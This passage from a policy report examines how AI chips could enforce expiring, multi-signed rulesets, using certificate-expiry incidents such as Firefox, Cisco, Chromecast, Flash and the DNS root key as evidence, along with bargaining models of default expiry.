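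Suppose the approvers intend ruleset 12 as a temporary measure, after which the chips should return to ruleset 11. Plain default to release would remove the ordinary rules along with the temporary cap, and the raised minimum version would stop the chips from reloading ruleset 11. The approvers could reissue the old rules as ruleset 13, but that would need new signatures, which a deadlock could prevent. It would be better to write the return into ruleset 12 itself, with the cap in force until 30 June and the old rules after that. The version number would not have to go down, and the change would need no further signatures, though it would still need trusted time.

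Numbering the rules separately from the code that enforces them would also help. Caliptra already keeps separate version numbers for different components. A guarantee processor could have one minimum version for its firmware, which would rise with every security fix, and another for the ruleset. Owners could then install a fix without accepting a new rule, and the approvers could allow a return to an older ruleset without bringing back old firmware flaws.

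If a single minimum version number covered both security fixes and rules, an owner whose rule had lapsed might have to choose between keeping a known security flaw and installing an update that restored the rule. After installing the update, the owner couldn't return to the earlier version. Selling the chip wouldn't reset the minimum, because in Caliptra's design it stays the same when a device changes hands. A buyer in a state that never joined the agreement would get a chip that refused the older, more permissive versions.

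## How would a rule be renewed, and for how long?

Ruleset 12 in the example ends on 30 June. For a rule to be in force on 1 July, the approvers must sign a successor or an extension, and it must reach every chip in time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a basic configuration in which every approver signs each new ruleset and a majority can extend the current one if talks fail.

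### One cycle

With five approvers, a cycle could run like this:

1. In April and May the approvers negotiate ruleset 13. Their engineers write it as a file that contains a version number and an end date, 30 September.
2. Each approver inspects the file and signs it with its own private key.
3. The approvers publish the file with its five signatures, and owners install it during June.
4. The guarantee processor in each device checks the signatures, the version number and the end date, and then replaces ruleset 12.
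5. If one approver still refuses to sign in mid-June, any three of the five can extend ruleset 12 to 30 September instead.
6. If only two will sign the extension, the chips lock or fall back to their baseline on 1 July.

The report expects the approvers to be a small group of major states or blocs, partly because a larger group would take longer to agree. Smaller states could share a signature as a bloc. Because each file states its own lifetime, the approvers can choose a new term every cycle. They could return to the one-month terms suggested for the first rulesets if AI develops fast enough to require frequent rule changes.

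Designers also have to decide when a ruleset's lifetime begins. If it begins when the owner installs the file, an owner could let ruleset 11 run to its last day, then install ruleset 12 and get another full term, even if the approvers had already signed a stricter ruleset 13. This could delay the stricter rule by almost two terms. A fixed end date in the file avoids this, because installing late doesn't move the date.

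An extension can be a short message that identifies the current ruleset and gives a new end date. The basic configuration doesn't limit how often approvers can extend a ruleset, so three of them could keep ruleset 12 in force for years, while any repair to its code would need all five signatures. A low threshold also makes it easier to sign an extension in secret, as in the earlier example.

### What the chip checks

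Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode for k-of-n signing takes four inputs: the firmware file, each signature with its signer's name, the list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the threshold k. It first computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Each approver has signed that hash.

Suppose k is three, the authorised signers are A, B, C, D and E, and six signatures arrive in this order:

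- A's signature is valid, so the count is one.
- A second signature from A adds nothing, because A already counts.
- X is not on the list, so the code skips that signature.
- B's signature is corrupt and fails the check.
- C's signature is valid, so the count is two.
- B's second attempt is valid, so the count is three and the code accepts the file.

In the basic configuration, the device would run this check with k set to five for a new ruleset and three for an extension. Petrie and Aarne also suggest varying the threshold by the kind of update. For instance, all five approvers might have to sign a rewrite of the rules, while three could change the cap on training runs within a range that all five had agreed on.

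The signature check shows only that enough approvers signed the file, so the device must also check the version number and end date. It must read both from inside the signed file, because an owner could change anything outside it.

### One signature for the fleet or a licence for each chip

Ruleset 13 is the same file for every chip, so five signatures are enough for any number of chips. Anyone can copy the file and pass it on, and the approvers need their private keys only about four times a year, so the keys can stay in a vault. But a smuggler can download the file too. The file also can't contain a nonce from each chip, so each chip has to rely entirely on its own clock to enforce the end date.

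A separate licence for each device lets the authority refuse to license a particular chip, such as one that has gone missing. It also requires a register of chips and a signing service that runs continuously. A million chips need about 4 million 90-day licences a year, or 365 million one-day licences, which is nearly 12 every second. If three approvers must sign each licence, the service must produce three times as many signatures.

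Petrie's off-switch would need far more signatures, since each of the 10,000 security blocks on a chip produces its own nonce. If every block needed a separate signature once a day, a million chips would need 3.65 trillion signatures a year, or about 116,000 a second. One signature could cover a list of all of a chip's nonces, but every block would then need extra circuitry to confirm that its nonce was on the list.

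The two methods work well together. The approvers could sign rulesets every few months with keys from the vault, while an automated service signed short licences with a different key, which the chips would accept only for licences. A thief with the service's key could not change the rules, and could keep chips running only until the current ruleset expired, because the thief couldn't sign the next one.

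### Choosing the term

When the approvers tighten a rule, an unwilling owner can stay on the old one for at most

term + grace period + clock error.

With a 90-day term, three days' grace and a clock that is wrong by a few minutes, an owner could keep using the old rule for up to about 93 days after a new one is needed. If that need arises on a random day, about half the term will remain, so the average wait is about 48 days. Whether this is too long depends on what the new rule forbids. An owner with 90 days left could finish a 60-day training run that the approvers had just banned, but an owner with 30 days left could not.

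The argument for longer terms is that every renewal is another chance for something to go wrong. If each renewal fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one lapse in a year with m renewals is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

The table takes p as 1%, purely for illustration.

| Term | Licences a year for a million chips | Longest wait with three days' grace | Chance of a lapse in a year |
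|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 million | 4 days | 97% |
| 7 days | 52 million | 10 days | 41% |
| 30 days | 12 million | 33 days | 11% |
| 90 days | 4 million | 93 days | 4% |

The last column exaggerates the risk of short terms, because a machine that signs every day should fail far less often than a negotiation. To keep the yearly risk at 4% with daily renewals, each renewal would need a failure rate of about one in 9,000. Automated signing might achieve that, but five governments couldn't hold talks every day. Dalrymple's ten-minute updates would require more than 52,000 signings a year, which would be possible only if machines held the keys and signed without waiting for a person.

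Signing early also reduces the risk. If the approvers sign a 90-day ruleset every 60 days, owners always have 30 days to install the next one, and a dispute or fault would have to last longer than that to stop any chips. This takes six signings a year instead of four, and an unwilling owner can still delay a new rule for at most 90 days.

If a chip does everything during a grace period that it did before, owners will plan around the later date, and the grace period simply lengthens the term. Adding three days' grace to a one-day licence, for example, raises the longest time a chip can run without renewal from one day to four. A grace period is more useful if the chip does less during it, for instance if it continues to serve finished models but refuses to start a training run.

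### Offline sites and broken links

A data centre with no internet connection could receive the fleet-wide ruleset from a courier four times a year. Daily licences are harder to deliver this way. A courier could bring 30 for each chip, each valid for a different day, but the effective term would then be the time between deliveries. If each licence has to include a nonce from the chip, it must last longer than the courier's round trip. A one-way link could deliver dated licences every day without a courier, provided the chip has a reliable clock.

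Network failures do the most damage when many licences end together. If a million chips had 90-day licences that all ended on 30 June, and owners left renewal to the last day, the signing service would have to handle a million requests that day, as many as with daily licences, and a fault could stop the whole fleet. If the end dates were spread evenly over 90 days, about 11,000 licences would end each day, and a three-day fault would stop about 33,000 chips.

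The ruleset should change everywhere on the same day, because staggered dates would bring back the advantage of installing last. Licences could still end on different days.

### Losing, stealing and replacing keys

Petrie recommends both backup copies and hardware security modules for the signing keys. The modules are sealed devices that sign messages without revealing the key.

Under the basic configuration, losing even one of the five approvers' keys would block every new ruleset. Three of the other four approvers could still extend the current ruleset, but they could not replace the lost key, because changing the list of signers is also an update and would need all five signatures.

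A lower threshold for replacing keys would solve this, but four approvers could then expel the fifth by pretending its key was lost. It would be safer for each approver to register a spare key from the beginning and store it separately. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode allows only one key per name, so it would need a small change. Listing the spare under a second name would give that approver two votes.

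Stealing one approver's key isn't enough to sign a ruleset, but if a licensing service has only one key, whoever steals it could issue licenses. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key and giving each batch of chips a different key. If a million chips were split into 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 50,000 of them.

If someone steals the private key, the consequences depend on where the chip stores the matching public key. An update can change the guarantee processor's list of public keys. In Petrie's off-switch, the factory builds the public key into the circuit so that nobody can set it wrongly, by accident or on purpose. This also means nobody can replace it after a theft, and the thief could license those chips for as long as they worked.

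Approvers will also change for ordinary reasons, as states leave an agreement or blocs merge. A chip that has been in storage since ruleset 12 still has its old list of approvers, so it would reject ruleset 15 if only newer approvers had signed it. The Update Framework handles the same problem by having devices go through every version of the list in order, checking each against the one before. Chips could do this too if someone kept the old files, and if the chips used expired rulesets only to update their lists and never to run work.

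### When the cryptography fails first

Most of these precautions assume that only the holder of a private key can sign with it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and plan to move their own systems to newer methods by the middle of 2027. They are not publishing how the attacks work.

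Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves. The US government has not said which methods are weak, as Soghoian complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries affect ECDSA. Google plans to have Chrome stop trusting certificate authorities that rely on one common form of ECDSA, according to CyberScoop's *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (2026). Some former officials told CyberScoop that such moves have more to do with future uncertainty than with a significant break today.

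A broken signature scheme would be worse than a stolen key, because an attacker could forge signatures from all five approvers at once and k-of-n signing would give no protection. The attacker could then sign a ruleset with no restrictions, or one that removed the real approvers from the list. Using different schemes would limit the damage. If no more than two of the five approvers shared a scheme, an attacker who broke one scheme could forge at most two signatures, too few for an extension.

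On 2 December, the US National Security Agency advised operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve easily. According to Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, which reprints the announcement, the agency gives priority to firmware signatures and to the built-in hardware that other security checks depend on. These may be impossible to update after purchase, so some equipment may need replacing. An AI chip with a hard-wired ECDSA key would be one example. A chip built in 2028 that worked for three years would need its key to resist forgery until 2031.

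Suitable replacements already exist. The joint statement says that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for the change in October. According to PQShield's *CISA helps identify product categories ready for transition to PQC*, the signature schemes accepted by the US cybersecurity agency CISA include ML-DSA, which is based on mathematical lattices, and SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS, which are based on hashes.

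Post-quantum keys and signatures are much larger than ECDSA ones. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, gives 64 bytes for a common ECDSA public key, compared with 2,592 bytes for a public key in the strongest version of ML-DSA and 4,595 for a signature. Five of these signatures would add about 23 kilobytes to a ruleset, which hardly matters. In Petrie's off-switch, if each of 10,000 blocks needed its own signature, every renewal would take about 24 megabytes per chip, even with the smaller 2,420-byte signatures. Petrie estimates that the blocks would take up 0.5% of the chip, but he assumes a compact ECDSA circuit and gives no figure for a post-quantum one.

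Hash-based signatures suit rulesets particularly well. The chip already relies on a hash to check the file, so these signatures add little that a new mathematical discovery could break. An approver who signs four times a year would make only 40 signatures in a decade, and NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists an April 2026 draft with versions of SLH-DSA for keys that sign rarely.

Keeping backups is riskier with LMS and XMSS because each key consists of many one-time keys, and using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. If an approver lost its main device and restored a backup with an out-of-date record of which one-time keys had been used, it might reuse one. SLH-DSA doesn't need such a record.

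Newer schemes can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system depends on. The guarantee processor therefore needs spare memory and computing power for schemes that its designers haven't chosen yet. The approvers also have to switch schemes before the old one is broken, because they would authorise the new keys with signatures from the old keys. Once the old scheme is broken, a chip that missed the change can't distinguish the approvers' update from a forgery.

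Petrie proposes building several kinds of circuit into every chip, including some without public-key cryptography, because nobody can update the circuits later. One kind stores 10,000 secret random bits, and the authoriser has a copy. To renew a licence, the block requests 50 of those bits, chosen at random. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits, so an eavesdropper who recorded them all would have about 25 of the next 50. Guessing the rest would take about 2^25 attempts, or roughly a year if the block enforces a one-second wait after each.

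The method needs long licence terms because each renewal reveals part of the secret. Petrie suggests monthly licences, though frequent restarts would use up the secret's bits sooner. The authoriser would also have to guard a copy of every secret. If all 10,000 blocks on a chip used this method, the copies would take up 12.5 megabytes per chip, or 12.5 terabytes for a million chips. Anyone who stole them could license the whole fleet.

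## What has happened when real devices depended on a date?

No AI chip has yet had to enforce a dated ruleset, but many ordinary products have had a built-in end date. Usually the date belongs to a certificate, a signed file that certifies a public key for a stated period. A manufacturer uses a root certificate, whose private key it keeps offline, to sign an intermediate certificate, which it then uses to sign the certificates of individual devices or software. When an intermediate certificate expires, everything that depends on it can fail at once.

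Four of the five cases in this table involve certificates. The fifth, Flash Player, had a date written into the program itself.

| Product and date | Who depended on it | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox add-ons, 4 May 2019 | Millions of people | Nearly all add-ons | First full fix in under 9 hours, last one after 20 days |
| Adobe Flash Player, 12 January 2021 | 17% of desktop Chrome users visited a Flash site daily in 2017 | Flash content in web pages | Adobe intended the block, and some users got round it |
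| Cisco vEdge routers, 9 May 2023 | Owners of five router models | Contact with the central controllers | New software, with hands-on work for routers that had restarted |
| Google Chromecast, 9 March 2025 | Owners of two older models | Streaming to televisions and speakers | A fix after 5 days, or 11 for devices that owners had reset |
| Windows Secure Boot, from 24 June 2026 | Windows PCs with certificates from 2011 | New protection for the start-up process | Most PCs receive new certificates automatically |

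### Known dates with unexpected effects

Mozilla has required a signature on every add-on for its Firefox browser since 2015. Add-ons are small programs that block advertisements, manage tabs and so on. In 2019 there were more than 15,000, and nearly all relied on the same intermediate certificate, which expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May, according to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019).

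Saint-Andre and Miller's *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (2019) found that the engineers who ran the signing system knew when the intermediate certificate would expire, and that Mozilla had already generated a replacement. But the engineers believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates. Firefox did ignore them for individual add-ons' certificates, because Mozilla had turned off that check after an earlier outage, but it still checked the intermediate certificate. Mozilla's test plan did not include running the browser with the clock set to a future date, according to its *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019).

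Firefox checks add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so the failure spread over a day. Mozilla used that time to send out a change that postponed the check for people whose add-ons still worked. If chips all locked at midnight, their approvers would have no such time to respond unless the design included a grace period.

Mozilla worked on two repairs in parallel. One was a new version of Firefox that would check certificates against a different date. Mozilla chose the other, a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, so that existing signatures would pass again. An engineer had to drive to a secure site to use the root key, which was kept there in a sealed device. The team then issued the wrong certificate a few times, losing an hour or two with each attempt.

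Delivering the repair took much longer than making it. The fastest channel was a system for running experiments, which reached only people who had agreed to send Mozilla usage data. The system did not exist on Android. Some people turned on data collection just to get the fix. Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* lists as unresolved why Mozilla afterwards deleted a week of usage data for all desktop users. Mozilla eventually released eight versions of the fix and six browser updates. Before the repair reached them, some people lost data that their add-ons had stored.

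### When restarting makes things worse

Cisco's vEdge routers link a company's offices and take instructions from central servers called controllers. At 06:57 UTC on 9 May 2023, a root certificate expired, and the routers could lose contact with their controllers. Traffic kept flowing over existing connections for a limited time, but only if nobody restarted the router. Cisco told customers not to restart the routers or change network policies until they had installed new software, first on the controllers and then on the routers. Four days later, Cisco was still revising its guidance for customers with older software versions.

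A router that had already restarted could not rejoin the network to receive the repair, so somebody had to reach it through a separate connection, such as a console cable. Cisco told users to set the router's clock back to 5 May, wait two or three minutes for the router to recover its identity, let it reconnect, correct the clock and then upgrade the software.

Google's Chromecasts play video or sound from a phone on a television or speaker. On 9 March 2025, two older models began to reject users with an "untrusted device" error. Thomson (2025) reported that users had quickly traced the fault to one of Google's own intermediate certificates, which had expired after ten years. Google began to distribute a fix on 13 March, but a device had to be online to receive it (Google, 2025). By then many owners had tried to solve the problem by restoring the factory settings. A reset Chromecast couldn't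 complete its set-up until Google had also updated its phone app, and that update reached all users on 20 March.

Several owners wrote in Google's support forum that, instead of waiting, they set their phone's date back to early March and completed the set-up, after which the Chromecast could download the fix. One credited a method by Maciej Mensfeld, who had posted workarounds on mensfeld.pl. Changing the phone's date was enough, which suggests that the phone app was checking the certificate.

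In both cases, people recovered their devices by setting back a clock, which a secure clock is meant to prevent. An AI chip with such a clock would need another way to recover from a mistaken lock. It would have to be able to receive and check a renewal without relying on anything that might also have expired, such as a network login or a server's certificate. A signed ruleset on a storage device would meet that condition, provided the approvers' keys in the chip never expired.

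Cisco has also removed a date check altogether. It changed its newer software to accept a different certificate, the one that identifies each device, even after it expires, as long as it is genuine. This is a sensible fix for a router, where the expiry date is mainly a precaution, but on an AI chip it would remove the rule's time limit.

### A date set on purpose

Flash Player ran animations, games and interactive forms in web pages. In July 2017 Adobe announced that it would stop supporting the program at the end of 2020, because of security problems and falling use. The share of desktop Chrome users who visited a Flash site each day had fallen from 80% to 17% in three years, according to Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome*.

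Adobe ended support for Flash and also blocked Flash content from running, starting on 12 January 2021. According to Data Horde, a group that documents disappearing online services, Adobe had built the block into versions released since mid-2020, and the block relied on the computer's own clock. Content that was already open kept running until the user reloaded the page. Adobe let organisations' administrators list websites where Flash would still run, and it referred businesses that needed longer support to a partner company, HARMAN.

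Despite more than three years' notice, the block surprised some large users. TechNode (2021), a news site that covers Chinese technology, described a railway depot in Dalian whose computers lost access to the local dispatch system. Staff restored an older version of Flash from a backup and had most computers working by 10 p.m., but automatic updates then disabled Flash again. It took them about 20 hours to get every machine running. According to a later statement, the fault affected only newer computers and no trains. A minimum version number, as described earlier, would have stopped staff from restoring the older version.

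The South African Revenue Service (SARS) misjudged the date in much the same way as Mozilla had. On 18 January 2021 it apologised to taxpayers for assuming that Flash would keep working after Adobe stopped supporting it (SARS, 2021). It had moved its most-used forms to newer technology and had planned to convert the others during 2021. On 24 January it released its own browser, which could still run the Flash forms (SARS, *Update on Adobe Flash player issues*, 2021). It began to retire that browser on 13 December, after converting every form. Adobe's date did push the agency to finish the work, but almost a year late.

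### A date that the machine ignores

Secure Boot on Windows PCs relies on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. They began to expire on 24 June 2026, and the one for the Windows bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, expired on 19 October, according to Notebookcheck. If PCs enforced these dates, any without the replacement certificates would have failed to start.

PCs do not enforce the expiry dates on their Secure Boot certificates. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC with expired certificates starts normally and still installs ordinary updates, but can no longer receive new protection for early start-up. According to a personal blog post, *Secure Boot's 15-Year-Old Certs Are Expiring and Nobody Is Panicking Enough* (2026), PCs still start because the firmware stores the certificates without checking their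 dates. Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, reported that by late October all four of the 2011 certificates had expired and PCs without the new ones were still starting.

Boot firmware that ignores an expiry date avoids a mass failure, but it leaves the machine running under an old list of trusted software that nobody can update in the usual way. An AI chip would be in a similar position if its approvers' authority ended while its last ruleset stayed in force. Designers also can't rely on ordinary boot firmware to enforce an expiry date, since it may ignore the date.

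Windows Update, which delivers many of these repairs, also has a deadline. The certificates that PCs use to recognise Microsoft's update servers expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027, and administrators will need to take action on some versions of Windows, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026).

### Failures without an opponent

Mozilla, Cisco and Google all wanted their products to work again, as did the owners, so in each case the only party that could sign a repair was trying to do so within hours. Approvers who refuse to renew a ruleset may want the chips to stop, so a deliberate lapse could probably last longer than these outages did.

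These cases are also weak evidence about determined cheating. Owners got round the dates with a phone's settings menu or an old backup, so a clock the owner can set gives almost no protection. How long a sealed clock would hold out against a government laboratory remains untested by these cases. The railway depot and the tax agency come closest to a state evading somebody else's date, since both were public bodies and the date was set by Adobe, an American company. But neither was hiding anything, and Adobe itself offered ways to keep Flash running.

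These cases also can't show how often renewals fail, because certificates renewed on time rarely make the news. A system with a public record of every renewal is more useful for that.

### The internet's root zone

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, is a short list that directs queries to .com, .org, the country domains and so on. Since 2010 the root zone has carried digital signatures, which let resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, detect forged answers.

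The root zone's signatures expire, so it defaults to lock for resolvers that check them. If nobody made new signatures, those resolvers would soon reject the root's answers, and their users would lose access to most of the internet.

Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, signs the list with working keys that it replaces every quarter. A more important key, the key signing key (KSK), is kept in sealed devices inside safes and is normally used only to sign the working keys. This resembles the suggested split between vault keys for rulesets and an automated service for licences.

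The KSK comes out of the safe for a ceremony about four times a year. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the dates and tasks. IANA keeps the internet's central registers and belongs to ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names. The participants include Trusted Community Representatives, who are volunteers from the technical community in different countries and do not represent governments. Each of the two sites, both in the United States, has seven representatives who can help unlock the signing device, and at least three must take part. At each ceremony, the participants authorise a series of signatures that cover the next quarter, each valid for about three weeks.

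IANA leaves room for delays. Between July 2023 and November 2026, it held each ceremony 32 to 77 days before the start of the quarter it covered. If a safe broke or a flight was cancelled, there would usually be several weeks to try again. When the pandemic prevented travel, the representatives attended remotely, according to ICANN.

This is good evidence that a k-of-n group can meet a fixed deadline for many years. Frequent practice may help, since the people who renew the root's signatures do so every quarter, whereas Mozilla's certificate was two years old when it expired and Google's was ten. But they sign a list of keys that nobody disputes, so their record is much weaker evidence that five rival governments could agree on new rules four times a year.

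The system also depends on resolvers having roughly the right time. Each signature has a start and end time, which the resolver compares with its own clock. A resolver whose clock is months ahead will reject genuine signatures, and may then be unable to look up the time server that would correct its clock.

Replacing the KSK itself has fallen years behind schedule, unlike the renewal with a hard deadline, because no expiry date forces anyone to do it. The original plan was to change it every three years. ICANN scheduled the first change for 2017, then postponed it to October 2018 because many operators had not updated their systems. The next change took another eight years. The pandemic delayed preparations, and ICANN then abandoned a key generated in 2023 because, as Verisign explains, the key would have stayed in use after support ended for the devices that held it. Waiting may still have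 been wise, since changing the key too early could have cut off operators who were not ready.

The new key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, 21 months before its first use. Most resolvers adopt a new key automatically after they have seen it for 30 days with a valid signature from the old key. That delay gives the key's owners time to notice and revoke a forged replacement. An AI chip could apply a similar delay to changes in its list of approvers. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their trusted keys had adopted the new one.

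ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. Four days later, it announced that the change had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. The old key is still valid for resolvers that trust it, and IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules its revocation for 11 January 2027.

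A resolver that was switched off for all 21 months would have missed the new key, just as an AI chip kept in storage would miss a change of approvers. SIDN, the Dutch domain registry, warns in *New KSK-2024 trust anchor published on IANA website* that such a resolver would block every query for a signed name. Its operator can install the new key by hand or turn off signature checking. An AI chip's owner could not be allowed to do either, because choosing the trusted keys or turning off the check would let the owner remove the rule.

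## Does default expiry limit power or move it to the renewers?

Supporters of default expiry see the date as a limit on whoever controls the chips, while critics reply that it gives a new power to whoever has to sign the renewal. Unlike the people who sign the internet's root keys, the approvers of a chip ruleset would often disagree about what they were renewing, and each would know how a failed renewal would affect the others.

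### Two arguments about the same date

The argument that default expiry limits power starts from rules that have no end date. If every approver must sign a change, one approver can keep a rule in force that all the others want to abolish. The UN Security Council has the same problem, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution that would end an old measure. In 1993 the international lawyer David Caron called this power the reverse veto. An end date removes it, because the measure lapses unless its supporters win a vote to renew it.

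Caron also proposed something close to what Galbraith (2015) calls a trigger termination, a clause that lets someone other than the Council end a resolution. The chip equivalent would be a message that needs only one approver's signature to end a ruleset early, but unlike an expiry date, it works only if someone acts.

Renewal also makes people decide twice. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Gersen argues that the second decision can draw on information that nobody had at the first, which matters most when the first was likely to be wrong. He would especially favour temporary laws for newly recognised risks, because the public and experts often overreact to them at first. He also disputes the complaint that temporary laws take more effort. Supporters of a permanent law have to defend it against repeal every year, while few opponents bother to attack a law that will lapse in two years. He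 concludes that temporary laws could take more or less effort overall.

Default expiry may move power to the renewers because anyone who can refuse to sign a renewal can ask for something in return, and a 90-day term gives them four chances a year to do so. An approver can do this even if it has no objection to the rule. It might want a trade concession or access to a rival's models, and if the others believe its threat, it never has to carry it out. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie add that a group with enough votes could write rules that slow a type of chip used mainly by one state, or press the leading developer to share its technology.

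American states have long used sunset laws, many of which close a regulatory board on a set day unless the legislature renews it. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* presents sunset reviews as a bargaining tool that makes the legislature's veto credible and reduces the governor's influence over the boards. The expiry date limits the boards and the governor, and shifts the power they lose to the legislature.

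Both arguments mostly concern laws that stop applying when they expire. A chip rule stops applying at expiry only under default to release, so the limitation argument in its simple form covers only that case.

### How many refusals block a renewal

Suppose there are n approvers and a renewal needs k signatures. If r of them refuse, n − r are left to sign, and the renewal fails when n − r is less than k. The smallest number of refusals that blocks it is

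n − k + 1.

The table applies this to five approvers and shows what a successful block does under each default.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that block | Default to lock | Default to baseline | Default to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | One approver can stop every chip | One can confine every chip to the baseline | One can end the rule |
| 3 | 3 | Three can stop every chip | Three can confine every chip to the baseline | Three can end the rule |
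| 1 | 5 | Chips stop only if all five refuse | Chips fall back only if all five refuse | The rule ends only if all five refuse |

The reverse veto returns in the last row. If an extension needs only one signature, one approver can keep extending a rule that the other four want to end. Under default to release, owners could block this by not installing the extension, but under a lock they would have to install it or stop using their chips.

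The basic flexHEG configuration uses the first two rows, one for new rulesets and the other for extensions. One dissenter can therefore block a rule change, but the chips lock only if at least three refuse an extension.

Members might also have different numbers of votes. Aarne and Petrie consider this and suggest that even some large companies might negotiate a vote. They say that if a rule needs k of n votes to pass, a state needs n − k votes to block it alone, but the correct number is n − k + 1. For example, if a rule needs seven of ten votes, the other members can still pass it when a state with three votes refuses, so the state needs four votes to block it.

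A small group of approvers concentrates the power further. If an extension needs a majority of three approvers, any two can block it, or sign it without the third. Aarne and Petrie point out that two approvers who can block extensions could make demands of the third.

### What a refusal is worth

Counting refusals shows who can cause a lapse, but threatening to refuse gives someone leverage only if the lapse would hurt somebody. Economists and political scientists call the result of a failed negotiation the reversion outcome. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives the standard account of its effect, and studies referendums on local budgets. An agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law has already fixed. The worse the fallback is for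 the voters, the larger the budget they will accept to avoid it.

The fallback can be arbitrary. In Oregon, a school district that lost its budget referendum could still raise an amount based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a low 1916 figure would have larger budgets in the 1970s, because a no vote would leave their schools with less money.

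The same reasoning works for a ruleset. Put strictness on a scale from 0, where there is no rule, to 10, where the chips don't run. One state prefers 4. Another prefers 9 and writes the proposal, which the first state can only sign or refuse. The first state signs if the proposal p is at least as close to 4 as the fallback f:

|p − 4| ≤ |f − 4|.

- If failure means release, the fallback is 0, which is four steps from the voter's preference. The voter will sign anything up to 8, so the proposer asks for 8.
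- If failure means a baseline with a strictness of 6, the fallback is two steps away. The voter will sign nothing above 6, so the proposer gets 6.
- If failure means a lock, the fallback is 10, six steps away. The voter would sign anything up to 10, so the proposer gets the 9 it wanted.

Release protects this voter less than its name suggests, because the voter wants a moderate rule but will accept a strict one rather than have none. It does best when the fallback is close to its own preference, and a fallback of exactly 4 would give it 4.

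The result also depends on who writes the proposal. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for the case where the state at 4 drafts the ruleset and the state at 9 has to sign or refuse it.

| Fallback | Outcome if the strict state proposes | Outcome if the lenient state proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Release (0) | 8 | 4 |
| Baseline (6) | 6 | 6 |
| Lock (10) | 9 | 8 |

If expiry releases the chips from the rule, drafting the renewal text shifts the outcome by four steps. If expiry locks the chips, the strict state does well whichever side drafts, because it minds a lock less than its rival does. If the chips fall back to a baseline of 6, which lies between the two states' preferences, neither state has any leverage, because any change would leave one of them worse off and that state would refuse it.

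This result depends heavily on placing the lock at 10, which makes a complete shutdown only one step worse than the strict state's favourite rule. A shutdown that also stopped hospital and banking services would be much worse than that. If the lock is placed at 14 or more, even the strict state would accept 4 rather than let the chips stop, so whoever drafts the ruleset gets exactly the rule it wants, whether that is 4 or 9. The approvers could share this advantage by taking turns to write the draft.

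### What the model leaves out

Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote, complete knowledge of the voters' preferences, no deals across issues, and a fallback that the proposer cannot change. The version here also assumes, as *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) does, that a rule two steps too strict is exactly as bad as one two steps too lenient. Any of these assumptions could be false for a ruleset.

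A proposer who can try again may do much better. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, model a legislature in which one person makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the previous vote. In a wide range of settings, she gets her favourite policy whatever the initial default. If that held for chips, who drafts the proposals would matter much more than whether the chips lock or release at expiry. But an approver with a veto can refuse every proposal and keep the default, so it never has to accept a result it likes less. The finding is more worrying for votes in which no state has a veto.

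A proposer is weaker when it doesn't know what the other side will accept. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), such a proposer can let the other side pick from a menu of options. Under some conditions the proposer's best menu is so wide that the other side often gets its first choice. In the example with release, a menu of every rule from 0 to 9 would let the voter choose 4, whereas a proposer who knew the voter's preferences would have obtained 8. States that keep their limits secret are therefore safer from this kind of pressure, though they also risk an accidental lapse.

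Uncertainty also bears on Gersen's point about information. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* models a proposer who can choose what to reveal before the other side decides. If both sides are sure to want to move away from the fallback in the same direction, the proposer does best to reveal nothing. Two states are in that position if both want some rule and face release if they fail to agree. The expiry date makes them sign again, but it gives the drafter no reason to share what it has learned about the risks.

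Renewals also repeat, which a model of a single vote cannot capture. A state that refuses in June needs the others' signatures in September, which should discourage frivolous threats. Repetition could also reward a state that carries out one threat early to make later ones believable.

### What sunset laws suggest

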